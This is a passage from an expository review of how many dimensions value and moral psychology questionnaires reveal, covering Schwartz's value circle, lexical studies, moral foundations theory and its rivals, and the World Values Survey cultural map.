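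We can make a rough check with real answers from the 2012 study. The squared eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to the same total as its squared entries (9.18 in the six-item example), so we can calculate n₂ from the average and standard deviation of the correlations. Schwartz and colleagues report an average of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.23 for the 171 correlations between their 19 factors in the six-point samples, which gives an n₂ of about 7.5. The eleven-point samples, with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.29, give about 6.5.

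The model removed measurement error and a general rating tendency from the factors these figures describe, so noise in the answers is unlikely to explain the figures. They are close to the corrected n₂ of 6.5 that Del Giudice found for 30 facets of personality. But they depend on the questionnaire, whose items Schwartz and colleagues wrote and selected to distinguish 19 values.

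## Value lists drawn from dictionaries and from people's stated goals

Schwartz took many of his first items from a survey of 36 values that the social psychologist Milton Rokeach built in the 1970s. Rokeach built it without a theory of how the values relate to one another. He gathered candidates from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, then kept those that differed most in meaning and correlated least with one another. Eighteen are goals in life, such as freedom, salvation or a world at peace, and eighteen are ways of behaving, such as being honest, obedient or forgiving. People rank each set in order of importance.

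Rokeach analysed the rankings and concluded that the 36 values probably could not be reduced to a smaller number of factors. His selection of values made this result likely, because factor analysis groups items that correlate and he had tried to leave those out. Ranking, like centring, also pushes the correlations slightly below zero on average (to about −0.06 for a list of eighteen). But Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky later mapped Rokeach's values with multidimensional scaling and found that they formed a circle.

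In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) tried to recover Schwartz's ten values from Rokeach's items. They used a Dutch household panel whose members have rated Rokeach's 36 values from 1 to 7 every year since 2008. They first assigned the items to the ten values by meaning and excluded six. They excluded cheerfulness, happiness and self-respect because these did not count as values under Schwartz's definition, "family" and "love and sexuality" because they were too ambiguous in Dutch, and salvation because it belonged to religion, which they treat as a separate dimension.

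They then mapped the other 30 items in ten subsamples of the 6,768 people who answered in 2008, starting every item at the position the theory predicts. They dropped five more items (hard-working, courageous, competent, independent and logical) that fell in the wrong region, fitted badly or had several meanings. They moved four others to a different value. Freedom, which Schwartz counts as self-direction, appeared with universalism in all ten maps.

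The remaining 25 items cover eight of the ten values, as none were suitable for power or tradition. The eight lie in the expected order, and a map of the same values from the European Social Survey looks almost identical (0.97 on an index where 1 is a perfect match). But the items within each value are only loosely related, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.62 for benevolence and only 0.18 for self-direction. The starting positions and the choice of items both made the circle more likely to appear, so the match is weak evidence about what else Rokeach's list contains. The discarded items include family, love and salvation, which many people would probably mention early if asked what matters most to them.

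### Words from the dictionary

The lexical method leaves less of the choice of items to the theorist. *From Affect to Values* explains that the method assumes people are more likely to have a word for a characteristic the more significant it is. Researchers search a dictionary for words that could name a value, shorten the list, and ask people to rate how important each remaining word is as a guiding principle in their lives. They then run a principal component analysis on the ratings.

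Aavik and Allik were the first to derive value dimensions from dictionary words, in Estonia in 2002. They found 560 value words, cut them to 78 and had 294 people rate them. The ratings yielded six components: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realisation. All six loaded on one broader dimension, which may be the same general rating tendency that Borg and Bardi found in answers to Schwartz's questionnaires. The six components correlated only moderately with Schwartz's values, and each related to several of them.

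In *Lexical Derivation of the PINT Taxonomy of Goals*, Wilkowski, Fetterman and colleagues (2019) started with 1,060 English words for goals. Two samples, totaling 1,026 people, rated how committed they were to approaching or avoiding each goal. Four components replicated: prominence, inclusiveness, negativity prevention (keeping bad things from happening) and tradition. A shorter questionnaire produced the same four components among another 1,396 people. *A psycholexical Study of Virtues in the Dutch Language* used a narrower pool of 153 words for virtues and found six components in ratings by 400 people.

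Comparing languages is harder because the word lists differ. *German-Dutch Comparison of Factors of Psycholexically Derived Values* uses ratings of 641 Dutch words by 634 people and of 496 German words by 456 people. For each language, it extracts one factor, then two, and so on up to eight, and traces the order in which the factors emerge. It then uses 168 items common to both lists to check how well the Dutch and German factors match.

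In 2016 Boele De Raad and colleagues compared value words from the Netherlands, Austria and Spain and found five shared components. Schwartz, in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*, objected that none of the five was about security. The only word that named it directly came 43rd in a component about competence and self-realisation. This is a real weakness of the method, because a component needs several correlated items, and a value with a single word can hardly form one, however much people care about it. Security can still matter a lot to people. In the Chinese study of Schwartz's 19 values, the stability of society ranked first.

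De Raad's team, in turn, pointed out that Schwartz's list has almost nothing on beauty. Schwartz answered that researchers in 20 countries had the chance to add missing values to his original survey, and none of them proposed aesthetics. He also noted that the team had to drop most of the words unique to each language before looking for a common structure, which gives up much of the coverage that a dictionary is supposed to provide. In *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values*, De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017) replied to each of his points and compared how well the two approaches cover the domain of values.

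### Goals sorted into piles

Psychologists who study motivation have drawn up much longer lists. Chulef, Read and Walsh collected 135 human goals from the research literature and asked people to sort them into groups. In *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017) found that this list contained few things that people try to avoid, such as rejection or anxiety, and nothing on purity, punctuality or empathy. Many of the motives they added came from an earlier study in which people read descriptions of individuals with 43 different personality traits and listed the motives such individuals would have. The new list had 161 entries, including "a world at peace" and "to procrastinate".

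The researchers asked 489 people in the United States to sort the 161 motives into as many piles as they liked, with a recommended limit of 30, because rating the similarity of every pair would have taken 12,880 judgements per person. For each pair, they counted how many people had put both motives in the same pile. A clustering program then merged the most similar motives into groups, and the groups into larger groups, until all the motives were joined in a single tree.

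The number of clusters in a tree like this depends on where researchers choose to cut it. Talevich and colleagues cut it at five levels, which gave 44, 25, 14, 9 and 3 clusters. Three of the researchers settled the finest level by discussion, keeping clusters apart if they differed clearly in meaning. For the levels in between, they tried various cuts and kept those that produced the most coherent groups. The three broadest clusters are meaning, communion (relations with others) and agency (competence and success). Family, health and religion each stay separate until the final merger into three, and appreciating beauty has its own cluster at the finest level.

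Sorting goals into piles measures how similar their meanings are, while a value questionnaire measures how important people find them. Participants were told to set aside their own values and group the goals by common themes. Being a good parent and having a good marriage go together in the piles because both are about family. In a factor analysis of importance ratings, they would go together only if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. If everyone rated a goal as vital, its ratings would vary too little for the analysis to link it to other goals, but participants could still sort it by theme.

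The two tasks therefore give different results. Power lies opposite universalism on Schwartz's circle, but in the sorting data power and morality are only on separate branches. Talevich and colleagues also describe an older study by Wicker and others, who factor-analysed importance ratings of 56 motives and got groups that did not match the motives' meanings. Grouzet and others asked people in 15 cultures to rate the importance of 57 goals. They had written the items to cover 11 categories, which they summarised with two axes: intrinsic against extrinsic goals, and self-transcendence against the physical self.

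Importance ratings sometimes produce more than two axes, however. Aunger, Foster and Curtis (2021), in *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives*, used evolutionary theory to predict 15 motives, including hunger, disgust, nurture and play. A factor analysis of answers from 500 people in the UK recovered 14 of the 15, all except comfort. This supports their distinctions, but a questionnaire designed around 15 motives was more likely to produce 14 factors than two.

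### Values added to Schwartz's list

Several teams have kept Schwartz's values and added to them. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* adds animal welfare to Schwartz's 19 values. Its questionnaire asks people to choose the most and least important values from a set, so they can't rate everything highly. Three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, supported both the 19 values and animal welfare as a distinct twentieth.

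Two other candidate values, "peace of mind" and religion, came from a survey on crime prevention in the German city of Mannheim. In it, 3,272 residents answered the 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire and a second one that sociologists and criminologists use. Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019) analysed the answers in *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's value circle …?* They sorted 33 items of the second questionnaire into Schwartz's ten values and these two.

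Peace of mind fit the circle well, but its items cover a clear conscience, inner harmony, family life, respect for the law and care for the environment, so it may partly be a blend of values already on the list.

Religion fit much worse than any other value, contributing by far the most to the map's distortion. Its position near tradition, conformity and security made sense, but its two items formed their own component in the principal component analyses. Borg and colleagues rejected low ratings, missing answers and skewed distributions as explanations for the poor fit, because other items were more extreme in those respects. They concluded that part of religion fits the circle and part is unique, and that for most people it is not very systematically related to the standard values.

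*Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values* (Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko, 2015) describes a local list of goals built from open questions in Istanbul. The researchers had asked 239 students and working people why people work, and 142 students and parents what being successful means. Removing duplicates left 79 work goals and 75 achievement goals, which larger groups then rated. Factor analysis gave 12 factors for work and 11 for achievement, and a second analysis sorted these factors into three groups: social norms, personal growth and worldly rewards.

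The team then wrote 23 items from these factors, added one item for each of Schwartz's ten values, and gave all 33 to 593 students. On the map of their answers, Schwartz's ten items appeared in the predicted order, and the 33 items fell into nine regions. Schwartz's values took up eight of these, because power shared a region with achievement, and hedonism with stimulation. The ninth was a new type of value at the openness end, where the local list has goals such as enthusiasm, keeping busy and using one's full capacity. No local item fell near universalism, but people explaining why they work have little reason to mention the welfare of strangers. The students also gave openness and conservation similar priority, although the theory places them in conflict.

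All these lists consist mostly of things people want. In *What is the "Opposite" of a Value?*, Wilkowski, Williamson and colleagues (2022) added goals that most people consider undesirable and found three more factors, which they named elitism, rebellion and disrepute. On their maps, elitism lay opposite inclusiveness, rebellion opposite tradition, and disrepute opposite prominence. The same pattern appeared with Schwartz's values in two further samples of 280 and 261 people. Universalism, for example, lay opposite elitism rather than another value. So power and universalism conflict on the usual circle partly because it includes nothing that contradicts universalism more directly.

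### Content, task and stopping rule

| Study | Item pool | Task and method | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | Rokeach's 36 values, cut to 25 | Ratings, map | 8 of Schwartz's 10 values |
| Aavik and Allik | 78 Estonian words | Ratings, components | 6 |
| Wilkowski and colleagues (2019) | 1,060 English goal words | Ratings, components | 4 |
| *A psycholexical Study of Virtues in the Dutch Language* | 153 Dutch virtue words | Ratings, components | 6 |
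| Talevich and colleagues | 161 motives | Sorting, clusters | 44, 25, 14, 9 or 3 |
| Aunger and colleagues | Items for 15 predicted motives | Ratings, factors | 14 |
| Borg and colleagues | Schwartz's 21 items | Ratings, components | 3, 4 or 5 |
| Tevrüz and colleagues | 10 Schwartz items, 23 local ones | Ratings, map | 9 regions |

In the Mannheim row, the people and the items stay the same, so the differences come from the stopping rule alone. The sociologist Helmut Klages had proposed three dimensions of values: security and convention, creativity and engagement, and hedonism and materialism. Borg and colleagues extracted three components from the answers to Schwartz's 21 items, and these matched Klages's dimensions. But the Kaiser rule, the scree plot and parallel analysis all indicated four or five components. With four, hedonism separated from materialism, and the components matched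 the four quarters of Schwartz's circle. Where the researchers stopped also explains much of the gap between 12 factors and three groups in Istanbul, and all of the gap between 44 clusters and three in the sorting study.

Other differences come from which items the questionnaires included. Religion, elitism, rebellion and disrepute became factors when researchers included enough items about them. A questionnaire without questions about animals could not have produced an animal welfare factor, nor could Rokeach's items have produced a power scale, whatever rule researchers used to decide how many factors to keep.

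A bigger pool doesn't always produce more components, though. The dictionary studies in the table used between 78 and 1,060 words, yet all found four to six components. One likely reason is that they had few respondents for so many words. If 456 people rated 496 words at random, the largest eigenvalue would be about 4.2, compared with about 1.2 for 3,272 people and 21 items. With that much noise, a small group of related words can easily go undetected or fail to replicate in a second sample, which leaves only the broadest components.

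### Do new values stay on the circle?

Schwartz replies that the lexical researchers misunderstand his theory. It predicts that any value people name, in any language, will fall somewhere on the circle according to the motives it serves, but it doesn't fix the list of values. People in different cultures may label different points or draw finer distinctions in one part of the circle than in another.

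Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016), in *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, reanalysed ratings of the Estonian words and found the value circle in them, even though nobody had chosen the words with the circle in mind. The factors from earlier analyses also fit on the circle, as do peace of mind and most of the Istanbul goals. Borg, Hermann and colleagues argue that the circle is a better model than a list of factors, because factor analysis tends to add a factor for each new kind of content while the circle keeps its shape.

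Multidimensional scaling gives every item a position, so having a place on the map is weak evidence that the item fits there. The distortion an item causes is more informative, and religion caused a lot of it. Schwartz himself writes that a sphere, which needs a third dimension, would probably be more accurate than a circle, and that looking at it from different sides would change which values seem close together.

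Adding values can raise the effective dimensionality even if they fit the circle perfectly. In the earlier example of 19 evenly spaced values, position on the circle accounted for 40% of each value's variance. If a researcher adds 19 more values of the same kind in the gaps, all 38 lie exactly on the circle and the Kaiser rule still gives two factors. But the effective dimensionality rises from 8.1 to 9.8 by n₂ and from 12.6 to 20.5 by n₁, because each new value has variance that it shares with no other. In a real questionnaire, some of that variance would be measurement error.

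Whether religion appears as a separate factor can depend on how many questions cover it. Schwartz's 21 items include one about religious belief, and in Mannheim it loaded on the conservation component along with rule-following and security. The second questionnaire had two religious items, which formed their own component among the same 3,272 people.

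## Questionnaires on moral judgement: moral foundations theory and its rivals

Value questionnaires measure what a person finds important in life, while moral psychologists study the narrower question of what makes people judge an act right or wrong. The most widely used answer is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, people are born prepared to learn several separate moral concerns (five in the standard early list), which each culture then develops in its own way.

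| Foundation | Concern | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting others from suffering | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Equal treatment, returning favours, not cheating | Individualizing |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's own group | Binding |
| Authority | Respect for rank and social order | Binding |
| Purity | Avoiding what seems disgusting, unnatural or degrading | Binding |

The individualizing foundations are about protecting individuals, and the binding foundations are about holding groups together. In the United States, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on the other three.

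Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, write that the theory's founders never insisted on a fixed number of foundations. To qualify as a foundation, a concern should be common when people judge others, trigger automatic feelings, appear in most cultures, show signs of being innate and have a plausible evolutionary explanation. None of these criteria involves factor analysis. A badly fitting five-factor model is therefore more direct evidence against the questionnaire than against the theory, although most of the debate about the number of foundations has relied on the questionnaire.

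### Thirty items in two formats

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 scored items, with three relevance items and three judgement items for each foundation. Respondents answer relevance items by rating how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is to their decisions about right and wrong. They answer judgement items by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, such as "I am proud of my country's history". Two extra questions, including one on whether being good at maths is relevant to a moral judgement, are used to identify people who aren't paying attention.

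The questionnaire's designers tested models with one to six factors on 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries. Five correlated factors fit best, but the comparative fit index (CFI) was only 0.824, well below the usual standard of 0.95. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, collected later CFIs for the five-factor model, including 0.829 in New Zealand, 0.681 in South Korea and 0.679 in Sweden. In a study of 27 countries, the five-factor model of a 20-item version did not converge, meaning the software could not settle on a solution. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, also failed to recover the five factors from 1,496 students' answers to a Dutch translation of the short version.

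Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, derived a structure from the data instead. They recruited 428 British voters through social media around the time of the Brexit referendum and reported three factors: traditionalism, compassion and liberty. They broadly confirmed these factors in a second sample of 322 people.

This count depends on two decisions. First, Harper and Rhodes added nine items about liberty, which other researchers had proposed as a sixth foundation, and the liberty factor consists entirely of those items. Without them, the analysis would probably have produced two factors much like the binding and individualizing groups. Second, their parallel analysis indicated five factors. They extracted five, found that the last two had only two or three items each, and kept three to keep the measure simple and coherent.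 That is a reasonable way to build a scale, but another researcher could have reported five factors from the same output.

### How a wording effect can pass for a moral dimension

Some of the misfit may come from the two answer formats. One person may call nearly every consideration "extremely relevant" but agree with few of the statements, while another does the opposite. Items in the same format will then correlate even if they share no moral content.

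Suppose a questionnaire covers only care and loyalty, and that these two concerns are unrelated. Each has two relevance items and two judgement items. Every item loads 0.6 on its concern and 0.5 on a factor for its format, which reflects how generously a person uses that answer scale. Multiplying the loadings gives the correlations between items:

| | Same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
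| Same concern | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Different concern | 0.25 | 0 |

The eight eigenvalues are 2.83, 1.83, 1.39 and five of 0.39, so the Kaiser rule gives three factors for a questionnaire about two concerns. The first factor is overall agreement, and the second contrasts care with loyalty. The third contrasts relevance items with judgement items and has no moral content. But a researcher who expects every factor to be moral may well find a moral meaning for it, such as a preference for abstract principles over particular causes, because judgement items tend to be more concrete and political than relevance items.

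A bifactor model can separate these influences. Each item loads directly on both a narrow factor, such as care, and a broad factor, such as the relevance format, that it shares with many items of different content. In a hierarchical model, broad factors affect the items only through the narrow ones. In the example, a bifactor model with one factor for each concern and one for each format reproduces every correlation exactly.

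Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, fitted a bifactor model of this sort to answers from 464,229 people in five samples, and the fit improved greatly. The correlations between the foundations and people's attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions also changed, so ignoring the format can distort these correlations as well as the number of factors. Wormley and colleagues leave open whether the format factors also measure something of substance.

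Results for the relevance items alone suggest the same. In data from a large replication project, a five-factor model of those 15 items reached a CFI of 0.94 both in Western countries (4,971 people) and elsewhere (1,997 people). However, a shorter questionnaire is easier to fit, so the format may not fully explain the result.

### Seven foundations, or thirteen factors

Zakharin and Bates started from a model with format factors and added to it step by step. They recruited 2,271 people in Britain, excluded those who failed the attention checks, built the model on half of the rest and checked it on the other half. They then tested it, without further changes, in four existing datasets with 9,225 people. The table gives the CFI at each step for three of these datasets.

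| Model | Estimated parameters | Mostly Western adults (7,130) | US adults, 2014 (1,052) | Chinese students (452) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five foundations | 100 | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.607 |
| Adding two format factors | 130 | 0.877 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Adding binding and individualizing factors | 161 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.835 |
| Adding two foundations | 172 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.871 |
| Adding a left-right factor | 202 | 0.955 | 0.952 | 0.911 |
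| Adding a general factor | 232 | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.932 |

Care and fairness kept all their items. Loyalty split into loyalty to "clan" (family and community) and loyalty to country. Purity split into purity, which covers disgusting or unnatural acts, and sanctity, which covers God's approval, chastity and the roles of men and women. Authority lost an item to each of the new foundations and narrowed to a concern with hierarchy.

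Each of the two new foundations is based on only three items. But each set includes both relevance and judgement items, so a shared format can't explain why the items group together.

The left-right factor captures how answers shift together across the political spectrum. People who score high on it are more likely to object to rich children inheriting a lot of money, and less likely to say that children need to learn respect for authority. The general factor raises the answers to all 30 items. It could reflect overall moral concern or a habit of agreeing. People's average ratings on Schwartz's questionnaires have the same ambiguity. We can't tell which explanation is right from these data, because the questionnaire has no reversed items, on which agreement would indicate less moral concern.

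The final model has 13 factors: seven foundations, the binding and individualizing factors, two for format, one for left and right, and the general factor. Calling it a seven-factor model means deciding that the other six are not foundations. Going from five to seven foundations improved the fit only slightly, raising the CFI by 0.02 to 0.04. The format factors raised it by 0.06 to 0.19, though they added about three times as many parameters.

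The model is also very flexible, with 232 parameters for the 435 correlations among the questionnaire's 30 items. It is unlikely to fit only noise, because it also succeeded in new samples, but in the Chinese sample it missed the standard for two of the three fit measures.

### The revised questionnaire

In 2023 Atari and colleagues replaced the questionnaire. Critics had complained that "fairness" mixed equality with proportionality. If one worker produces twice as much as another, equality means paying them the same and proportionality means paying the first one double. A person can care about both, or neither, so the two aren't opposite ends of one scale. The revised version measures six foundations (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity). For all 36 items, respondents rate how well a statement describes them or their opinions.

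The team developed it in three studies across 25 populations, partly to get beyond "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) samples. The main test, with 3,902 people in 19 populations, supported a six-factor model (CFI = 0.979).

This is a large improvement, but the number six came from the theory. According to the supplement to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, the team wrote items for each of the six foundations and then ran a separate exploratory analysis on each set, with the number of factors fixed at one. This procedure helps find items that belong together, but it can't reveal a seventh foundation for which nobody wrote items, and it makes a split within one of the six hard to see.

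When Zakharin and Bates tested the revised questionnaire in Britain and the United States in 2023, they found support for the six foundations but again had to divide loyalty, this time into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country. Researchers have also validated the revised questionnaire in Italy and Turkey.

*Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices* (Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues, 2026) reports an acceptable fit for six factors among 765 people in Poland. Proportionality was the only foundation related to the belief that doctors have more potential than workers to save lives, which supports separating it from equality. *The Spanish moral foundations questionnaire-2* (Magallares, Frisari and Catena-Fernández, 2026) tests the six-factor structure on 956 people and reports that the Spanish version has good measurement properties.

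Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published their study plan in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* before collecting data. They will recruit about 1,200 people and compare a six-foundation model with a seven-foundation one. If the statistical criteria disagree or the evidence is not strong, they will prefer the simpler model. Fixing this rule in advance prevents the kind of judgement call that reduced five factors to three in the British data.

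### Six factors that barely differ

The evidence for the two broader groups is weaker than the evidence for the six foundations. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reanalyses answers to the revised questionnaire from 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. A model with six correlated factors fit well (CFI = 0.980). A hierarchical model, which put care and equality in the individualizing group and the other four foundations in the binding group, fit about as well (CFI = 0.978). But the two groups correlated at 0.97 in that model, so they were almost indistinguishable.

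Equality loaded only 0.41 on its group, while each of the other five foundations loaded above 0.90. These loadings imply that the other five correlate with one another at about 0.79 or more and with equality at about 0.4. The effective dimensionality of the six foundations, measured by the index n₂, is therefore at most 1.8.

In Ghana, a six-factor model fits well even though people's scores on those factors vary along little more than one dimension. A good fit shows that the foundations are distinguishable, but they can still be very highly correlated. Schwartz's data had the opposite mismatch, with a two-axis map but an effective dimensionality of about seven.

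The Ghanaian study suggests that the two groups may have merged because people there do not separate duties to individuals from duties to the community as the theory assumes. In the ethics of the Akan, the country's largest ethnic group, caring for others is part of belonging to a community. But the same pattern would appear if participants tended to give similar answers to every statement. The participants were also students at a single university, and the individualizing scale was unreliable (Cronbach's alpha of 0.40).

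### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues derive their list from game theory. They regard morality as a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation and predict one type of morality for each type of cooperation. So far they have identified seven:

| Type of cooperation | What people regard as good |
|---|---|
| Helping relatives | Love of family |
| Working together for mutual benefit | Loyalty to the group |
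| Exchanging favours | Reciprocity |
| Settling conflicts by displaying strength or generosity | Heroism |
| Settling conflicts by giving way | Deference |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Fairness |
| Respecting prior possession | Property rights |

They object that moral foundations theory merges kinds of cooperation that should be separate and leaves out others, such as heroism. They also consider purity and care, as the theory defines them, to be non-moral.

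Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa wrote a questionnaire for the seven types and compared it with the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire in *Mapping morality with a compass* (2019). Across four studies, the results supported their seven factors but not the older questionnaire's five. Adding factors for the older questionnaire's two formats raised its CFI, a measure of model fit, to 0.910 among 1,042 people in Britain, which was still too low.

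Zakharin and Bates have since provided a partial answer, because their larger model of the same 30 items fits. But that model gives up the five-foundation structure, so Curry and colleagues were right about that structure. Supporters of moral foundations theory can also add foundations, and some researchers have proposed liberty, honour and ownership. Ownership would overlap heavily with Curry's property rights.

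The comparison was between a new questionnaire written to separate seven types and an older one with known faults, so it is weak evidence that morality has seven parts. Ethnographic records provide separate support. They describe all seven kinds of behaviour as good, and most of the seven appear in most cultures. These records show what people agree on, which a factor analysis would miss.

*Moral molecules*, by Curry, Alfano and colleagues, also leaves the number open. It describes "at least" seven types and treats morality as a combinatorial system, in which simple elements combine into more complex ones. Seven elements give 21 possible pairs.

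### A single template of harm

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein think the foundations do not exist as separate mechanisms. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), they argue that people judge an act by how closely it resembles one template, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. To be judged immoral, the act must also break a norm and provoke negative feelings. Harm here means perceived harm, so someone who condemns flag burning may see damage to the nation where another person sees only burnt cloth.

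They support this with several experiments. In one, people judged sentences with an invented verb, such as "John gished Mary", under time pressure. Participants condemned John more when the sentence had a victim, when he acted intentionally, and when Mary cried instead of laughing. Since the verb had no meaning, the condemnation must have come from these cues. In another experiment, people sorted 60 acts, and the more harmful an act was, the faster they classed it as immoral. When 100 people wrote down the first immoral act that came to mind, over 90% named one with a victim, such as murder or theft.

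Schein and Gray also argue that the foundations overlap too much to be separate mechanisms. In scenarios that other researchers had written to isolate single foundations, judgements of harm and purity correlated above 0.87. In the original questionnaire, loyalty and authority correlated at 0.88, which Schein and Gray point out is higher than the reliability of either scale. The comparison with reliability is misleading, although the overlap is still large. Raw scores from scales this unreliable could hardly correlate at 0.88, so that figure must be an estimate with measurement error removed, while the reliabilities describe the raw scores.

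A single template can produce many values. If people recognise five kinds of agent, 20 kinds of harmful act and 15 kinds of victim, the template allows 5 × 20 × 15 = 1,500 varieties of moral judgement. Gray and Pratt (2024) likewise argue in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* that many values can arise from one moral mind, because culture shapes what people perceive as harm. Schein and Gray compare the foundations to genres of music, which describe differences without explaining what produces them.

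### Replies from both sides

Haidt, Graham and Ditto replied on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that Gray's team claims all morality reduces to harm, but mostly tests whether harm is the most common or most important concern. Haidt and his co-authors accept this weaker claim for Western cultures and think it possible elsewhere. They also accept that people tend to imagine a victim when an immoral act has no obvious one.

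They also object to the methods. Gray and Schein had reported that liberals and conservatives judge alike, but the samples had only 79 to 111 people, and the "conservative" group included everyone who did not call themselves liberal. Tests on such small samples, with moderates counted as conservatives, could easily miss a real difference. The critics add that fairness repeatedly emerged as a separate concern in the same studies.

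Researchers also disagree about how separate the foundations are supposed to be. Haidt and his co-authors say they never claimed that the foundations were sealed-off mental modules, only that people are born ready to moralise five or more classes of concern. Schein and Gray answer that this weaker claim can't be tested, since it is compatible with almost any overlap between foundations. They also point out that Haidt has described the modules as "little switches in the brain".

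The harm account has a similar difficulty. Schein and Gray hold that seeing an act as harmful makes it seem immoral, and that seeing it as immoral makes it seem harmful. A high correlation between ratings of harm and immorality therefore can't show which judgement came first. The experiments with invented verbs can show that harm causes condemnation, but they don't rule out other causes.

The relative importance of harm and disgust in opposition to genetically modified food depends on which groups are compared. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, calculated that perceived harm predicts moral judgement of such food 30 times better than disgust does. Inbar and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Gray & Schein (2016)*, objected that this analysis treated all opposition to the food as moral. When they compared absolute opponents, whose opposition is supposed not to depend on risks and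 benefits, with other opponents, disgust had 2.7 times the weight of perceived risk.

Haidt and his co-authors also asked why, if everyone uses the same template, liberals and conservatives see harm in different places. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues, 2026) draws on twelve studies to argue that this is because the two sides make different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable. These assumptions explained the link between ideology and moral judgement, usually better than the moral foundations did, and changing them experimentally changed people's moral evaluations.

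This is better evidence for the harm account than the small early samples provided. But Womick and colleagues need four clusters of possible victims to describe how people disagree: the environment, the "othered" (marginalised groups), the powerful and the divine. So even if moral judgement has one mechanism, describing how people's judgements differ requires more than one variable.

### What a count of moral factors describes

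The harm account's count of one and the questionnaires' counts of three to seven measure different things. Gray and Schein count the mental processes that produce moral judgements, while factor analysts count the patterns in how people's answers differ. A single process can produce many patterns, as the 1,500 varieties illustrate. Several processes can also produce a single pattern, for example if party loyalty leads people to adopt a whole set of positions together.

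The patterns also depend on what the items mention. Harper and Rhodes cite an experiment in which liberals strongly endorsed loyalty when the question was about a labour union instead of the country. A questionnaire with more items about unions might weaken the link between loyalty and authority, and therefore weaken the binding group.

Two studies can arrive at the same number of moral concerns but list different ones. Zakharin and Bates arrive at seven, as does Curry's team, but only four or five entries match: family or clan, the larger group or country, hierarchy or deference, and fairness, which may also cover reciprocity. Care, purity and sanctity appear only on Zakharin and Bates's list, and heroism and property only on Curry's. Together the lists name nine or ten concerns. Neither includes liberty, which formed its own factor among British voters once the questionnaire included items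 about it.

Particular distinctions within morality therefore have better support than any total number of parts, and it would be a mistake to treat five, six or seven as that number. For example, loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country were distinct in British and American samples with both the original and the revised questionnaire, even though the two have different items and answer formats.

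## National surveys and the two axes of the World Values Survey

Psychologists mostly use questionnaires on values and morality to compare individuals, while political scientists have used similar questions to compare countries. The political scientists' best-known result is a map with two axes, based on data from the World Values Survey. The survey started in 1981 and gives a common questionnaire to representative samples in each country. It covers almost 100 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to the IHSN, a network that catalogues household surveys. Together with the European Values Study, which shares many of its questions, it had covered 117 countries or territories and more than 638,000 respondents by July 2020, according to the blog post *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020*.

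The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey Association, developed its cultural map with Wayne Baker and later with Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The association writes in *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) that human belief systems "boil down to these two major dimensions". Taken literally, this is a claim about what people believe, but the map is built from narrower data.

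### Ten indicators, one row per country

The axes come from ten indicators. Eight are single questions, and the other two, on children's qualities and political priorities, each combine several. The table gives the answers that place a country towards the traditional end of the first axis or the survival end of the second.

| Traditional end | Survival end |
|---|---|
| God is very important in my life | Order and stable prices matter more than free speech and having a say |
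| Children should learn obedience and religious faith rather than independence and determination | I am not very happy |
| Abortion is never justifiable | I would not sign a petition |
| I am very proud of my nationality | Homosexuality is never justifiable |
| More respect for authority would be a good thing | You have to be very careful in dealing with people |

The analyst averages each country's answers, which reduces a sample of a thousand or more people to one row of ten numbers, and then uses factor analysis to look for patterns in how these rows differ. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the variables, explains that the two indices are the countries' factor scores after a varimax rotation. Every country has the same weight, so India influences the axes no more than Estonia does.

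Inglehart's theory links each axis to a stage of economic development. When a society moves from farming to industry, religion and traditional authority lose influence, and the country moves towards the secular-rational end of one axis. When industry gives way to a knowledge economy, more people grow up taking survival for granted and care more about autonomy, tolerance and political participation, which moves the country towards the self-expression end of the other axis.

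This interpretation does not come from the factor analysis, and descriptions of the axes have varied. In its 2023 release, the association defines the second axis by how free individuals are from obligations to their kin, although none of the five indicators mentions kin. Some items have also moved between axes. In the original map, abortion belongs to the first axis and homosexuality to the second. Welzel later replaced the axes with secular and "emancipative" values, and included abortion, homosexuality and divorce in the emancipative index. The blog post's map of 105 countries also puts those three on one axis.

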